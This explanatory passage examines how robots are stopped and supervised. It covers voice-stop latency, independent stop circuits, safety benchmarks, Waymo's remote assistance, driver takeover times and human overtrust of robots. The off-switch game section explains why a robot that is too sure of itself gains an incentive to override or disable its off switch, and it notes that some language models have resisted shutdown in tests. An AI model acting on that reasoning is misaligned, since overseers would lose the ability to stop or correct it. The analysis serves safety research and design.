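Recognition also takes time, partly because the software has to judge when a speaker has finished, as the survey *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026) explains. The robot in *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants* (2024) took an average of 1.29 seconds to respond after someone finished saying "stop". In *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025), the language model alone took about 1.2 seconds per command, though the model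 was already old at the time. At half a metre per second, the kitchen robot would travel about 65 centimetres in 1.29 seconds, before it began to brake.

The planner may then misread the order. "Stop" could mean that the robot should freeze, put the pan down or stop talking, or the grandmother could be speaking to the child. A model may also never have learned to halt. In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that could hold a conversation but had no training in controlling a robot. It never responded correctly to an emergency stop. They then trained it on recorded tasks with orders such as "Stop!" inserted, and it responded correctly every time.

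Liu and colleagues' humanoid runs two copies of the model, so that one can listen while the other acts. If the listening copy interprets speech as an order to stop, it interrupts the other. The robot stopped in all 30 trials, although that result is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. When people gave it a new task instead, it switched in 93.3% of trials. In the failures, it replied aloud but carried on with the old task. Failing in the same way after "stop" would be especially dangerous, because the reply would suggest that the robot had understood. The researchers add that many earlier systems cannot be interrupted in the middle of an action.

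Even a correctly understood order can take effect late, because most controllers for robots that handle objects now plan movements in batches called action chunks, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the controller predicts ten movements, carries out five, and then replaces the rest with a new chunk. If "stop" reaches the controller only as a new instruction, the order has to wait for the next chunk. At 20 movements a second, five movements last a quarter of a second. The controller also bases each chunk on a single observation (*Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, 2026), so the robot may still be acting on a view of the kitchen from before a child ran in.

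The planner also cannot rely on halting the controller by withdrawing its instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports a simulation in which researchers gave six versions of such controllers an empty instruction. With all six, the robot started moving in every episode, and with five of them it often completed a task that nobody had asked for. The experiment did not test stopping midway through a task, but it suggests that these controllers move by default, so halting them requires a separate command.

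### A stop that bypasses the model

In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) built a wheelchair-mounted arm that handles "stop" and "pause" separately from other requests. A small program on a laptop listens for the two words at all times. When it detects either, it sends a halt straight to the program that moves the arm, without using the language model, the learned controller or the internet. Any other request must follow a wake phrase. A language model then turns the request into a structured order, and a set of fixed rules checks the order before the arm moves.

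The arm halted in all 20 tests, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the arm's last movement. The language model's route was less reliable. It handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly, and the arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. If the stop had depended on the same route, some of those errors could have been failures to halt.

The test was small and easy. Lab members gave the orders at a fixed tray, and a study with wheelchair users is still awaiting ethical approval. Twenty successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest halts took. The detector is ordinary software on a laptop, so it cannot replace a certified emergency stop. Someone like Henry Evans, who cannot speak, needs a switch operated by a head movement or a breath.

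Still, the design is right and costs little. A Chinese-language commentary on the legal website Mondaq makes the same case for robots in general. It argues that speed limits, spatial limits and interlocks should in principle be independent of the model's judgement, and that a robot should stop or do less when its sensors disagree, instead of continuing to act on the model's guesses.

### Whose order counts

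Xiao and Cossovich note that a wheelchair's microphone picks up a carer's speech as easily as the user's. Suppose a robot is washing a man with dementia. He says "stop", and his daughter says "carry on, he's nearly done". If the daughter holds the account and the planner gives priority to the account holder, the robot will obey her.

The developers of the surgical system suggest training it on the voices of the surgeons who will use it, which could make it more accurate. But a nurse who sees the arm pressing on the patient must also be able to stop it, and a system trained on surgeons' voices might not recognise her order. Fear, illness and age also change voices, so the system could fail to recognise even a familiar voice when someone most needs to stop the robot.

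A simpler rule is that the robot obeys "stop" from anyone within earshot, but only certain people can restart it. When two people disagree, the robot stays stopped until someone allowed to restart it has looked at what is wrong. The daughter could restart the robot after checking on her father, but not by shouting over him. A remote operator who wants to continue while a dinner guest objects would also have to check first. A television or a child's game will sometimes halt the robot by mistake, but for most household tasks this is a tolerable nuisance.

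The rule needs an exception for a patient suspended in a robot's arms, because the robot still has to put her down after she says "stop". In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson write that safe states are hard to specify in advance, since a kitchen with a child in it presents too many scenarios to list. Designers can at least decide what "stop" means for each task they advertise. The commentary on Mondaq recommends deciding who may press the emergency stop, when a remote operator must intervene, and what the robot does if it loses its connection, and testing these arrangements before launch.

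### The off-switch game

A robot could also understand an order perfectly and still have a reason to ignore it, even without a survival instinct. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so preventing that helps it reach the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give such a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

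Their game has one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be positive or negative. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but only she knows U. It can act without asking her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide.

If the robot acts, the expected value is E[U], where U is the value of the action. If it defers to someone who permits the action only when U is positive, negative values become zero, and the expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U] or 0, and it is greater than both whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

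Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to the person has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm.

But a person who makes the wrong choice with probability p blocks some good actions and permits some bad ones. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p, so it only beats acting when p is below 0.4.

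| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Acts at once | 2 |
| Defers to a person who never errs | 6 |
| Defers to a person who errs 20% of the time | 4 |
| Defers to a person who errs 50% of the time | 1 |

In the last row, the person's choice is equivalent to a coin toss, so the robot can learn nothing from her and does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, but that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

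In their own model, human error does less harm than it does with a fixed p, because mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. In that model, the robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the person's choices become more random.

### Robots that are too sure

A robot may become more certain as it learns, which gives it less reason to defer. In the example, the threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is harmful. The two always match when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is more likely to help than to harm. If, after months of clearing tables, the robot puts the chance of harm at 1%, it does better by overriding anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is completely certain defers only to a person who never errs.

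Designers cannot solve this by making the robot uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. A household robot that waited for approval before handling each plate would be easy to stop but of little use.

The probabilities the robot uses in its calculation, which come from its designers or training data, may also be wrong from the start. If they leave out the possibility that a guest hates having an arm near her face, the robot will treat her "stop" as a mistake. Ryan Carey developed this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), with examples in which programming errors remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified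 module. The safety controller behind an emergency stop button is such a module.

The robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded is a further weakness. If it could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

Later work has changed the game's other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it so that chance sets the value of the action at the start and only the person learns it. This allows researchers to calculate the robot's best choice for many more kinds of belief and human error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. For example, the robot's camera might see behind a cupboard door when the person can't. They found that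 a robot may then avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational.

The game poorly describes current learned controllers, which mostly imitate recorded movements and do not weigh the value of obeying. It is more relevant to planners, which choose between actions. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the concern is not purely theoretical.

A deeper limitation of the game as a basis for a right to stop is that the robot defers to a person because her choice is evidence of what is good for her. But a competent patient who tells a robot to stop washing her is entitled to be obeyed even if the wash would do her good. How often she misjudges what is good for her should matter only if stopping endangers her or someone else. The original game also includes only one person, so it cannot settle a dispute between a father and his daughter.

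### Tests of safety judgement

If a robot can recognise danger itself, people need to tell it to stop less often. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has built a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV to test this ability. The first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included questions based on hospital reports of injuries. With the best set of written rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the desired answer to 94.7% of these questions, compared with 49.2% for random guessing.

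*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the test, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a rule about the robot's limits. In one scenario, a three-year-old has his grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge how serious it is, and predict whether a proposed action would help.

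GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. Judging actions was harder, and the top score for predicting how an action would affect the risk was 74%. Models also recognised risks less well in videos than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5. In the image test, models had to point only to objects that the robot could safely handle, for example because they were light enough. The best model broke this rule 38.6% of the time. More time to reason generally helped, and a model given extra training on 200 examples broke the rule less often than every other model tested.

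In the part of the benchmark most relevant to stopping, models must identify the last moment in a video when a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk about 1.2 metres. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones across the benchmark. The companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are more useful for showing which tasks are hard than for judging current robots.

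Other benchmarks test different abilities. SafeAgentBench mainly checks whether a model abandons a task when the instruction is hazardous. IS-Bench gives harmless instructions and lets dangers develop during the task, so the model must handle them and still finish safely, according to *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026). SafeVLA-Bench tests movements in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, on this benchmark, even controllers that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes.

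ASIMOV-Agentic, the latest in Google DeepMind's series, appeared on 30 July 2026 with Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of the planner's control over a separate controller, including whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. The launch post gives no scores for it and refers readers to a separate safety report.

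Google did publish ER 2's results on two other safety tests, which Utomo (2026) reproduces in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a software company. ER 2 scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, up from 47.2% for its predecessor, and 93.0% for detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1%. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

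This is a large improvement in a few months, but 93% is far below what engineers expect of a protective stop. Utomo adds that the live version of ER 2 accepts only one camera image per second. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second could enter the one-metre zone and touch the robot between two images.

The published descriptions of these benchmarks do not mention testing whether a robot obeys a person who tells it to stop mid-task. A model could score well on all of them and still fail to respond when the grandmother shouts. Google does not present its model as a substitute for safety equipment. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses such as healthcare, which would include deciding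 when a robot must stop lifting a patient.

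## What a human supervisor can do in time

Many companies rely on a person to step in when a robot's software fails or becomes uncertain. That person may be a nurse beside the bed, a driver behind the wheel or a remote operator on another continent. A supervisor protects people near the robot only if she can act before someone gets hurt.

### What a supervisor needs

Suppose a delivery robot has stopped with one wheel over the edge of the kerb. The remote operator needs information, such as a live picture of the wheel and the traffic behind the robot. She has to understand the robot well enough to know whether reversing will tip it over. She also needs the authority to abandon the delivery without asking a manager, a control that works, and enough time to use it before a bus arrives.

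A supervisor with authority, working controls and enough time can still fail if the information is wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had all three, including more than two hours to act, but they relied on a panel light that showed only whether the system had signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open. Thinking it was shut, they cut back the water that was cooling the reactor.

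Other supervisors can see the problem but have no control over the machine. Aurora, an American company that makes driverless trucks, gives its remote staff no access to the steering, brakes or accelerator. They can only offer information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can do so safely, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). This protects the truck from mistaken or malicious instructions, but a remote employee who spots a danger the software has missed cannot brake for it.

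The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A fair test of whether that oversight is real is whether the supervisor has the information, understanding, authority, control and time to intervene.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have asked more broadly when a machine is under human control at all. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about weapons and applied it to other machines, including self-driving cars. They were worried about the "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

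The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this person must understand what the system can do and be suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for it.

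A delivery robot has to track several kinds of reasons. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, sorts a driver's reasons into moral, strategic, tactical and operational ones. For the robot, the strategic reason might be to deliver a pizza while it is hot, the tactical one to overtake a slow walker, and the operational one to steer round a puddle. The moral reasons include leaving room for a wheelchair. A robot that squeezes past the wheelchair to save a minute fails the tracking condition, even if it steers well.

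Obeying the operator is also not enough. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a system can follow a person's immediate intentions perfectly and still fail to serve the more distant ones. For example, an operator who tells a robot to wait would not want it to wait on the only ramp down to the road.

Accounts of the theory differ on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven refer to the people who design and deploy the system, while the study of Tesla drivers refers to people in the environment where it operates. Under the first, narrower reading, a pedestrian's wish to be left alone counts only if the company already cares about it. The wider reading suits robots better, since the people they can hurt are often bystanders.

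The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. Suppose the robot knocks over an old man while its operator is helping another robot. The engineer who trained its controller cannot explain why the robot failed to stop, and the pizzeria that hired the robot knows nothing about its software. Control is probably best traced to the manager who decided how many robots each operator would supervise, provided that the manager knew what the robots could not do. If nobody in the company knew, the robot was not under meaningful human control even before the accident.

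Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine. A passenger lift has no attendant, but it goes where people want, and its engineers and inspectors answer for it. A supervisor is one way to meet the conditions when a machine is less predictable than a lift. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and looks for properties that engineers can build. The theory doesn't specify how many robots one person can supervise.

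### One person and many robots

Researchers estimate that number with a measure called fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person must then spend on it. The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

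If a delivery robot works alone for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of help, its fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10, meaning one operator can look after ten robots. A robot that a person moves directly has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one. An operator guiding NEO's arms through a chore can therefore serve only one home at a time.

The ten robots will sometimes need help at the same time, however. If each independently needs help 10% of the time, the chance that none needs it at a given moment is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The remaining 26% of the time, two or more robots need the same operator at once.

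The real situation is worse, because a robot waiting for help stays stuck while others join the queue. The last column of the table shows the average wait before the operator turns to a robot. The figures come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that the time between requests and the time each request takes vary randomly around the same averages of nine minutes and one minute.

| Robots per operator | Chance that two or more need help at once, ignoring queues | Average wait with queues |
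|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 8% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 26% | 2 minutes |

With five robots to supervise, the operator is idle about half the time. This idle time lets her answer quickly, though it may look like waste in the accounts. Speed matters because two minutes is a long time for someone in a wheelchair who cannot get past a stopped robot.

Operators manage fewer robots than the formula predicts, partly because, as Olsen and Goodrich themselves noted, the operator has to remember what each robot was doing and each interaction takes more effort as robots are added. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate this number. The models ignore the operator's own guess about how long a robot can cope alone. The less accurate this guess is, the fewer robots the operator can handle.

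*Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports an experiment in which remote operators helped automated vehicles past road works, with one to four requests at a time. Requests went unattended for the shortest time when there was only one and the longest when there were four. Operators also differed most from one another with four requests, so a company that sets its staffing by its best operator will overload the others.

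*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much human help one robot needed while it learned tasks such as handling a test tube, and calculated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time. No one ran ten robots together, and the paper warns that these averages don't set an upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Neglect time also measures how long a robot stays useful, which may be longer than it stays safe. For example, a delivery robot can still be making good progress towards a customer when it drives over someone's foot.

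The arithmetic above assumes that robots get into trouble independently, which is false when one event affects all of them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests caused a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company acknowledged that the delays added to the congestion. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the taxis were blocking others. Staff who help one car at a time may not know which to free first.

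*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates how many remote operators would be needed if all American cars drove themselves. If each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support them, but an emergency in which 147,000 cars needed help at once would overwhelm them. The rate of requests comes from Waymo's 2018 tests and is out of date. But if cars now need help less often, fewer operators would be needed on an ordinary day, and the shortage in an emergency would be larger.

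### How quickly people take over

A supervisor watching only one machine may still be too slow. Most of the evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers of control from car to driver. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. One analysis they cite, covering 520 cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 38 metres in 2.72 seconds and 275 metres in 19.79 seconds.

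A sizeable minority of drivers need far longer than the rest to take over control, so a warning timed for the average driver leaves them too little time. Takeover times measured in simulators can also differ substantially from those in real cars. According to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, demanding side tasks, such as answering questions on the phone, generally slow drivers down more than watching a video does, although studies disagree.

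A supervisor who reacts quickly may still react badly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In another study, drivers understood the traffic around them best with 16 to 30 seconds. Longer warnings eventually stop helping, and Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it.

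Some cars give much less warning than any of these studies recommend. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports road tests in which two cars signaled the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane, about a fifth of the average takeover time. A driver who relied on the signal would usually still be reacting as the car crossed the line.

These experiments mostly measure what people do once an alarm sounds. Watching for a problem without an alarm is harder. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth gave people a task much like supervising a robot that rarely goes wrong. They had to watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

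Reliable automation makes people check less. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a simulated flying task while an automatic system checked the gauges for faults. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They did well in both conditions if watching the gauges was their only job.

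People reasonably pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails, and telling supervisors to concentrate harder will not change this much. Shorter shifts and fewer other duties probably help more. Instead of asking people to watch the machine, a company can also have it call them when it needs help, as Waymo does.

### How Waymo's remote assistance works

On 4 February 2026, Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer of Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, told a US Senate committee that remote staff guide the cars but do not drive them. When Senator Edward Markey pressed him, he said that some of these staff work in the Philippines (The Straits Times, *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help*, 2026). Markey had written to seven companies the day before, and Waymo's reply on 17 February described the remote service in more detail.

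When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to a shared pool of staff, and the system assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car, or suggest a path round an obstacle. The car's software can accept the advice, delay acting on it or reject it, and the agent returns to the pool. An answer takes seconds on average. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the ambiguity before the agent replies.

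Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously, and they cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The one limited exception is for a car that has stopped in a fast lane next to the shoulder, which a specially trained agent can prompt to move off the road at two miles an hour. Waymo said in February that nobody had ever used this tool outside training. Tesla's letter to Markey said that its remote staff could, as a last resort, drive a car directly at up to ten miles an hour.

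Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Only the American staff handle collisions and other complex events. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by 30 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), but Waymo does not appear to have updated its figure for agents.

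The February figures come to about 43 cars for each agent on duty, although some of the cars would have been parked. If each request took half a minute of an agent's time, each car would have to run at least 21 minutes between requests, according to the fan-out formula. Outsiders can't check whether cars run that long, because Waymo treats the frequency of requests and its staffing ratios as confidential.

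The other six companies also refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey called for federal oversight of remote staff (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). His case for disclosure is strong, because nobody outside the companies can estimate how long a car would wait on a bad day without knowing how often cars request help.

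Markey's objection to overseas staff is weaker. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent abroad, compared with 150 for an agent in the United States. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that no research has set a limit for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second matters little when the agent needs several seconds to read and answer a question. Markey also complains that the agents in the Philippines do not need an American driving licence. This is more relevant because they may have to judge American road signs, though Waymo says it trains them on local road rules.

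An agent in the United States gave the wrong answer in the case that Markey's office cites against Waymo. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an empty Waymo stopped in Austin, Texas, on 12 January for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt, and several human drivers also passed the bus.

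The investigators have not yet explained the agent's mistake. Lack of time seems unlikely, since the car was standing still and could have waited. The agent may have had a poor picture, misread the question or hurried to the next request. The car could refuse unsafe advice, but this did not help because its software was already uncertain, which is why it had requested help. A company could require two agents to agree before a car drives past a possible school bus, which would add a few seconds.

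Remote staff who wait for a car to request help also can't correct an error the car doesn't detect. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the cars requested help. But if a car classifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to request help, and under Waymo's system nobody is watching the car to notice the mistake.

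Remote staff can help after a collision. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. The agent could not have prevented the collision, and Waymo doesn't claim that its agents can prevent collisions.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a system fails, people often blame the nearest human, who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Three Mile Island is one of Elish's examples.

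In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had the car's built-in emergency braking switched off whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver was looking away from the road, and her phone was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

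The driver was partly to blame, because someone watching the road could probably have stopped the car. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, for the reasons Mackworth found 70 years earlier, and had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The people who made those decisions had weeks to think about them, far longer than the seconds she had to react.

Remote staff could end up in the same position. Waymo told Markey that its software is always in charge of the driving, yet it also said that an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before returning to live work. Retraining someone who misjudged a school bus is sensible, but it becomes scapegoating if the company does not also examine the picture the agent saw, how the question was worded and how many other requests were waiting.

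Defenders of remote help reply that it need not resemble the safety driver's job. If the machine can reach a safe state by itself and wait there, the supervisor only has to answer a question about a stationary vehicle, without having to react within 2.72 seconds or stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Waymo states in its letter that its requests are not meant to help a car avoid a collision, and that a car that loses its connection can still find a place to pull over. Aurora, Motional, Nuro and Zoox describe similar arrangements.

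This is a good reply, and it shows how companies should design the job. However, it only works if waiting is harmless. A taxi can wait safely at the kerb, but taxis that stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out held up traffic across San Francisco. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available if necessary. That helps when demand for remote help builds up gradually, but in a sudden blackout the taxis are already on the road.

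For a delivery robot, the reply works if the robot chooses a waiting place that leaves room for a wheelchair and an operator answers within seconds. The operator should also be able to halt a robot that hasn't asked for help, for example when a pedestrian phones to complain. Letting her stop a robot is less risky than letting her drive it, as long as it slows to a controlled stop. The company should record how long each robot waited and how many others were waiting at the time. If an operator answers wrongly with six robots in the queue, investigators can then question the manager who set the staffing level as well as the operator.

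A robot holding a patient in the air cannot simply stop and wait for a distant operator. Its supervisor has to be in the room, with a control within reach, and has to look after only that patient until they are safely down.

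## Why people find it hard to overrule or leave a robot

A stop button protects people only if someone nearby is willing to press it. In experiments, people who were free to do otherwise have followed a guide robot minutes after watching it go wrong, kept working because a robot told them to continue, and left a robot running because it said it was scared. Trust, obedience and attachment can each keep people with a robot they would be better off leaving, and each has a different remedy.

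### Following a robot that has already failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to test whether people would follow a guide robot they had just seen perform badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, each volunteer followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, unaware that a hidden researcher controlled it. The robot guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly, for example by entering the wrong room and circling twice. Each volunteer then read a magazine article behind a closed door while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

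All 26 participants followed the robot. This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it first seems. There was smoke in the hallway they had arrived through and the robot was pointing to a real exit, so many sensible people would have gone the same way.

Smaller follow-up tests with another 16 people are more worrying. An experimenter told several of them that the robot had broken down, and most still followed it. Six people saw the robot point to a dark room blocked by furniture. Two headed for the room, two waited beside the robot, and two left the way they had come. Robinette told R&D World that only three of all 42 volunteers used the marked exit.

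Most of the volunteers were students who met the robot once, in a building where they could assume that somebody competent had put it there. By contrast, when the same team tested people in a computer simulation, without smoke or alarms, they did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the robot. In a later simulation, described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot pointed one way while the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. Explanations could therefore make overtrust worse, because a lost robot can give them too.

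*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people may delay leaving a building to wait for a robot to appear. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives overtrust as one reason for robots to keep out of the way during an evacuation instead of leading it.

A patient may likewise trust a lifting robot too much to stop it when it hurts her. Designing the robot to stop acting as a guide or helper once it detects a fault would probably help more than telling her that robots make mistakes. In Robinette's experiment, the robot was still lit up and pointing just after it had "broken down".

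### Obeying a robot supervisor

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), which Berzuk and colleagues cite in their argument about consent, Cormier, Newman and colleagues gave participants a dull task. Participants changed the extensions of computer files from "jpg" to "png", in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000, without knowing how many batches there would be. The supervisor was either a person in a lab coat or NAO, a small humanoid robot. If a participant tried to stop, the supervisor urged them on with phrases adapted from Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Cormier and colleagues counted participants as obedient if they were still working after 80 minutes.

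In one experiment, a person kept 86% of participants at a task, while a robot kept 46%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. Only 27 people took part, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Young and Cormier (2014) report in *Can robots be managers, too?* that the researchers had told participants three times that they could leave.

People may also have been obeying the researchers behind the robot. Cormier and colleagues raised this possibility, and noted that some participants may have thought the robot was malfunctioning. In *Please continue, we need more data* (2016), Denise Geiskkovitch and colleagues reported that people obeyed two machines that looked nothing like a person about as often as they obeyed a humanoid, with rates of 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a computer server with lights and a voice. The setting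 therefore probably matters more than the machine's appearance.

Results from later experiments conflict on how much authority a robot has. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), Haring, Satterfield and colleagues gave people a visual search task and had a coach urge them to continue whenever they asked to stop. In the first of two studies, participants continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 minutes with a robot.

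The closest recent replication found a narrower gap between obedience to a robot and to a human. In 2025, Konrad Maj and colleagues repeated the file-renaming task with Pepper, a larger humanoid. According to SWPS University in Poland, 63% of people obeyed the robot, compared with 75% for a human supervisor. People took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. Working slowly can be a quiet way to refuse, but people who do it are still staying in the session.

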